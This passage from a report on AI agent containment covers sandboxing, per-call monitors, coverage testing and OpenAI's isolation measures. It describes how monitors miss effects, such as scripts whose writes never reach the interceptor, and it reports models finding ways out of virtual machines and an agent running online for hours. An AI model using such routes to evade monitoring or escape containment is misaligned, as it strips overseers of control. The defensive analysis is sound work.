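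Chen and colleagues found no loss of ability on harmless tasks. The agent completed 90.0% of a sample from τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it. τ-bench is an earlier version of the customer service simulation that Advani used. The agent also completed all of a sample from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, both with and without Cordon.

Discarding the changes also worked better than repairing the real files. In 15 trials of a failed step, Cordon undid the changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial.

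Like Kairos, Cordon cannot delay a request whose answer the agent needs, and it cannot take back a message it has released. If the computer crashes while sending a message, Cordon resends it only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. It also cannot hold back the effects of a tool it cannot observe, so it either rejects the tool or records that an effect may have escaped.

### The cost of checking each call

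Checking tool calls one at a time adds much less overhead. *Auditable Agents* reports measurements for Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans the text in its arguments for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. It works with 14 agent frameworks and writes a signed, hash-chained record of every decision.

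Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, since a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

At these rates, a task with 200 tool calls would be delayed by less than two seconds in total and would raise two or three false alarms. The false alarms are probably the bigger problem, since each may interrupt the task or take up somebody's time. The result on attacks is also less certain than it looks. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of those an agent will face, a monitor that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. They were not a random sample, and attackers who know about the monitor can adapt.

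All these figures are for calls that reached Aegis. In the law firm's case, Aegis would have received the call that started the script but not the write the script made. A low delay and a perfect score on intercepted calls therefore don't measure coverage, which depends on the sandbox.

### Why nobody can simply vet the tools in advance

An operator might hope to avoid all this by approving only tools that never attempt anything forbidden. David and colleagues show that no general procedure can identify those tools. Call a tool T clean if it never attempts a forbidden effect, whatever input it receives. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a tool is clean. Then D would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program M, run on a given input x, ever stops:

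1. Write a tool T that ignores its own input and runs M on x.
2. If M stops, T attempts a forbidden effect. Otherwise T runs for ever and attempts nothing.
3. T is therefore clean exactly when M never stops on x.
4. Apply D to T. The answer reveals whether M stops on x.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem for every M and x, so D cannot exist. The argument applies to any language in which people can write arbitrary programs, which includes every shell. The Lean proof covers a more general statement and assumes the construction of T.

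Vetting is still possible despite this result. A person can read a short, single-purpose tool and establish that it is clean. An automatic checker can be safe if it rejects every tool it cannot prove clean, but it will then reject some clean ones. A clean tool may still break the contract in other ways, for example by exceeding a budget.

A monitor avoids the problem because it does not have to predict what T will do. It can let T run indefinitely and block the forbidden effect if T ever attempts it. This works only if the attempt reaches the monitor, so David and colleagues conclude that any tool an agent acquires while it works must run in a sandbox that preserves complete mediation.

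### What happens when the system changes

An agent system rarely stays as it was on the day somebody inspected it. Agents start subagents, users connect new tools, and suppliers update old ones. David and colleagues' adaptation theorem describes when a guarantee survives such changes. Let G be the arrangement of agents, tools and monitors at one moment, and let Safe(G) mean that this arrangement meets the conditions for the guarantee. A change p turns G into p(G). It preserves safety if

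Safe(G) ⇒ Safe(p(G)) for every G.

The theorem has three premises: the first arrangement is safe, every change preserves safety, and in any safe arrangement every trace that can occur satisfies the contract. It follows that after any finite number of changes, the system is still safe and its traces satisfy the contract. The proof is a short induction on the number of changes.

David and colleagues call their result an assumption schema because nearly all the difficulty is in the premises. An operator can still use it to work out what to check. If the law firm sets up its machine so that every new program starts inside the sandbox, it can establish once that starting a subagent preserves safety, instead of examining each subagent. Connecting a tool that runs on another company's server needs its own check. In Zhang and Zhang's constructed case, the harness loaded a new network service without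 notifying the monitor, and the change did not preserve safety.

After such a change, later changes that preserve safety do not repair the damage, because the condition applies only to arrangements that are already safe. The operator has to find the fault and establish mediation again. Replacing the language model does not undermine the guarantee, because the enforcement theorem holds for any model. But if the operator's confidence rests partly on tests in which an older model failed to find a way out, those tests are out of date once a stronger model replaces it.

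Subagents also make budgets harder to enforce. David and colleagues prove that if one contract is at least as strict as another in every respect, and both count costs and disclosures the same way, every trace that satisfies the stricter contract satisfies the other. An operator can therefore give a subagent a narrower contract than its parent's. But the result covers only a single trace, so if two subagents share one limit of ten emails, the monitor has to count their emails together.

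### Testing the record with known effects

An operator can test part of the assumption by causing effects on purpose and counting how many the monitor receives. The law firm could do this for its file writes:

1. Write a test script that creates files with unique names and keeps its own list of them.
2. Run it at quiet times and while the computer is busy, since recorders tend to lose events under load.
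3. Compare the script's list with the monitor's events. The share of files with an event estimates coverage for this route, and the details in each event show its fidelity.
4. Repeat the test with forbidden writes, and check on the disk that none of the files exist.

The last step is necessary because the assumption includes control. A recorder that reports every forbidden write just after it happens would pass the first three steps.

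A perfect score is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. The reasoning that gave a limit of about 3% for 100 tests without a loss also shows that 300 without a loss are good evidence of a loss rate below 1% on that route, and that it takes about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. The firm has to test each route separately, because a perfect score for the file tool is no evidence about scripts or scheduled jobs.

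No number of such tests can reveal a route that the testers did not think of. If the firm tests four routes and its computer has a fifth, the results are the same as they would be without the fifth. The testers are also likely to overlook the same routes as the people who placed the recorders, and in a small firm they may be the same people.

Somebody who did not build the system can also search for unknown routes, or an operator can look for them by reconciling the monitor's events with an independent record made during ordinary use. Either method can prove the assumption false with a single counterexample. If they find none, the operator has some reason for confidence, which grows with the skill and effort of the search.

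### OpenAI's containment measures

OpenAI changed how it contains its models after the break-in at Hugging Face. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the new arrangements from training to public release. The company no longer gives its most advanced models live internet access during training, a change Campbell (2026) had reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

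The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes OpenAI's three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the physical computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster of computers blocks internet access. OpenAI also monitors all use of these models. If the monitoring system detects that one has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the job automatically.

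OpenAI has its strongest models search continually for ways through these layers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways out of virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. Each discovery revealed a gap in the isolation that tests with known effects would probably have missed. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training, but the search cannot show that no other routes exist.

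OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, the model's output stops, so the system, like ClosureBound, does not let the model continue when it cannot check.

The 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured service. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for two and a half hours. A faster switch would have helped only if somebody had used it sooner, which is a good reason for the automatic stop.

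An automatic stop comes after the effect that triggers it. An agent that sends ten requests a second can send 350 in 35 seconds. A program that the agent has already started may also keep running after the stop, because it needs no further output from the model. A deployment therefore still needs mediation, since a stop only limits the damage once mediation has failed.

OpenAI also slowed its own work while strengthening its safeguards. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that new safeguards were guiding the pace of development. According to 日本時事新聞, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October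 while it investigated the internet access.

### Does a confined agent remain useful?

An agent with no access to outside systems can do little harm, but also little work. The law firm's agent, for example, has to email counsel and file briefs with a court. OpenAI's practice supports this objection to isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that when OpenAI's staff start using a new model for their work, they use it outside the research sandbox, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At that stage it relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, other safeguards and monitoring.

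The observability assumption requires only that every effect in the modelled classes pass through the monitor, so it can hold without full isolation. The contract determines which of those effects are allowed. A gateway that forwards every request still mediates all of them. The agent loses access to a website only if the contract forbids it or the gateway cannot describe the request well enough to apply the contract.

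For the document agent, the loss could be small. The firm could run scripts in a sandbox without a network connection, and give the agent one tool for email and another for court filings, both behind the monitor. A script could still summarise a brief, and the agent could then send the summary through the email tool. This setup would let the firm enforce its folder rule, approval rule and limit of ten emails. The agent could not use a new website or install new software until somebody at the firm approved it. The main drawback would probably be the time that person spends on approvals, and each approval would open a route that needs its own check.

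The objection is stronger for an agent that does research on the open web, because nobody can list in advance the sites it will need. If the operator lets it fetch any page through the gateway, the record of its requests may be complete, but the contract would rule out very little, and any request could carry confidential data in its URL. To prevent this, the operator has to keep confidential files away from the agent or accept that it will sometimes have to wait for a person's approval. In the Flowsh tests, such approvals let the agent complete most of the harmless runs that it could not complete under the restrictions alone.
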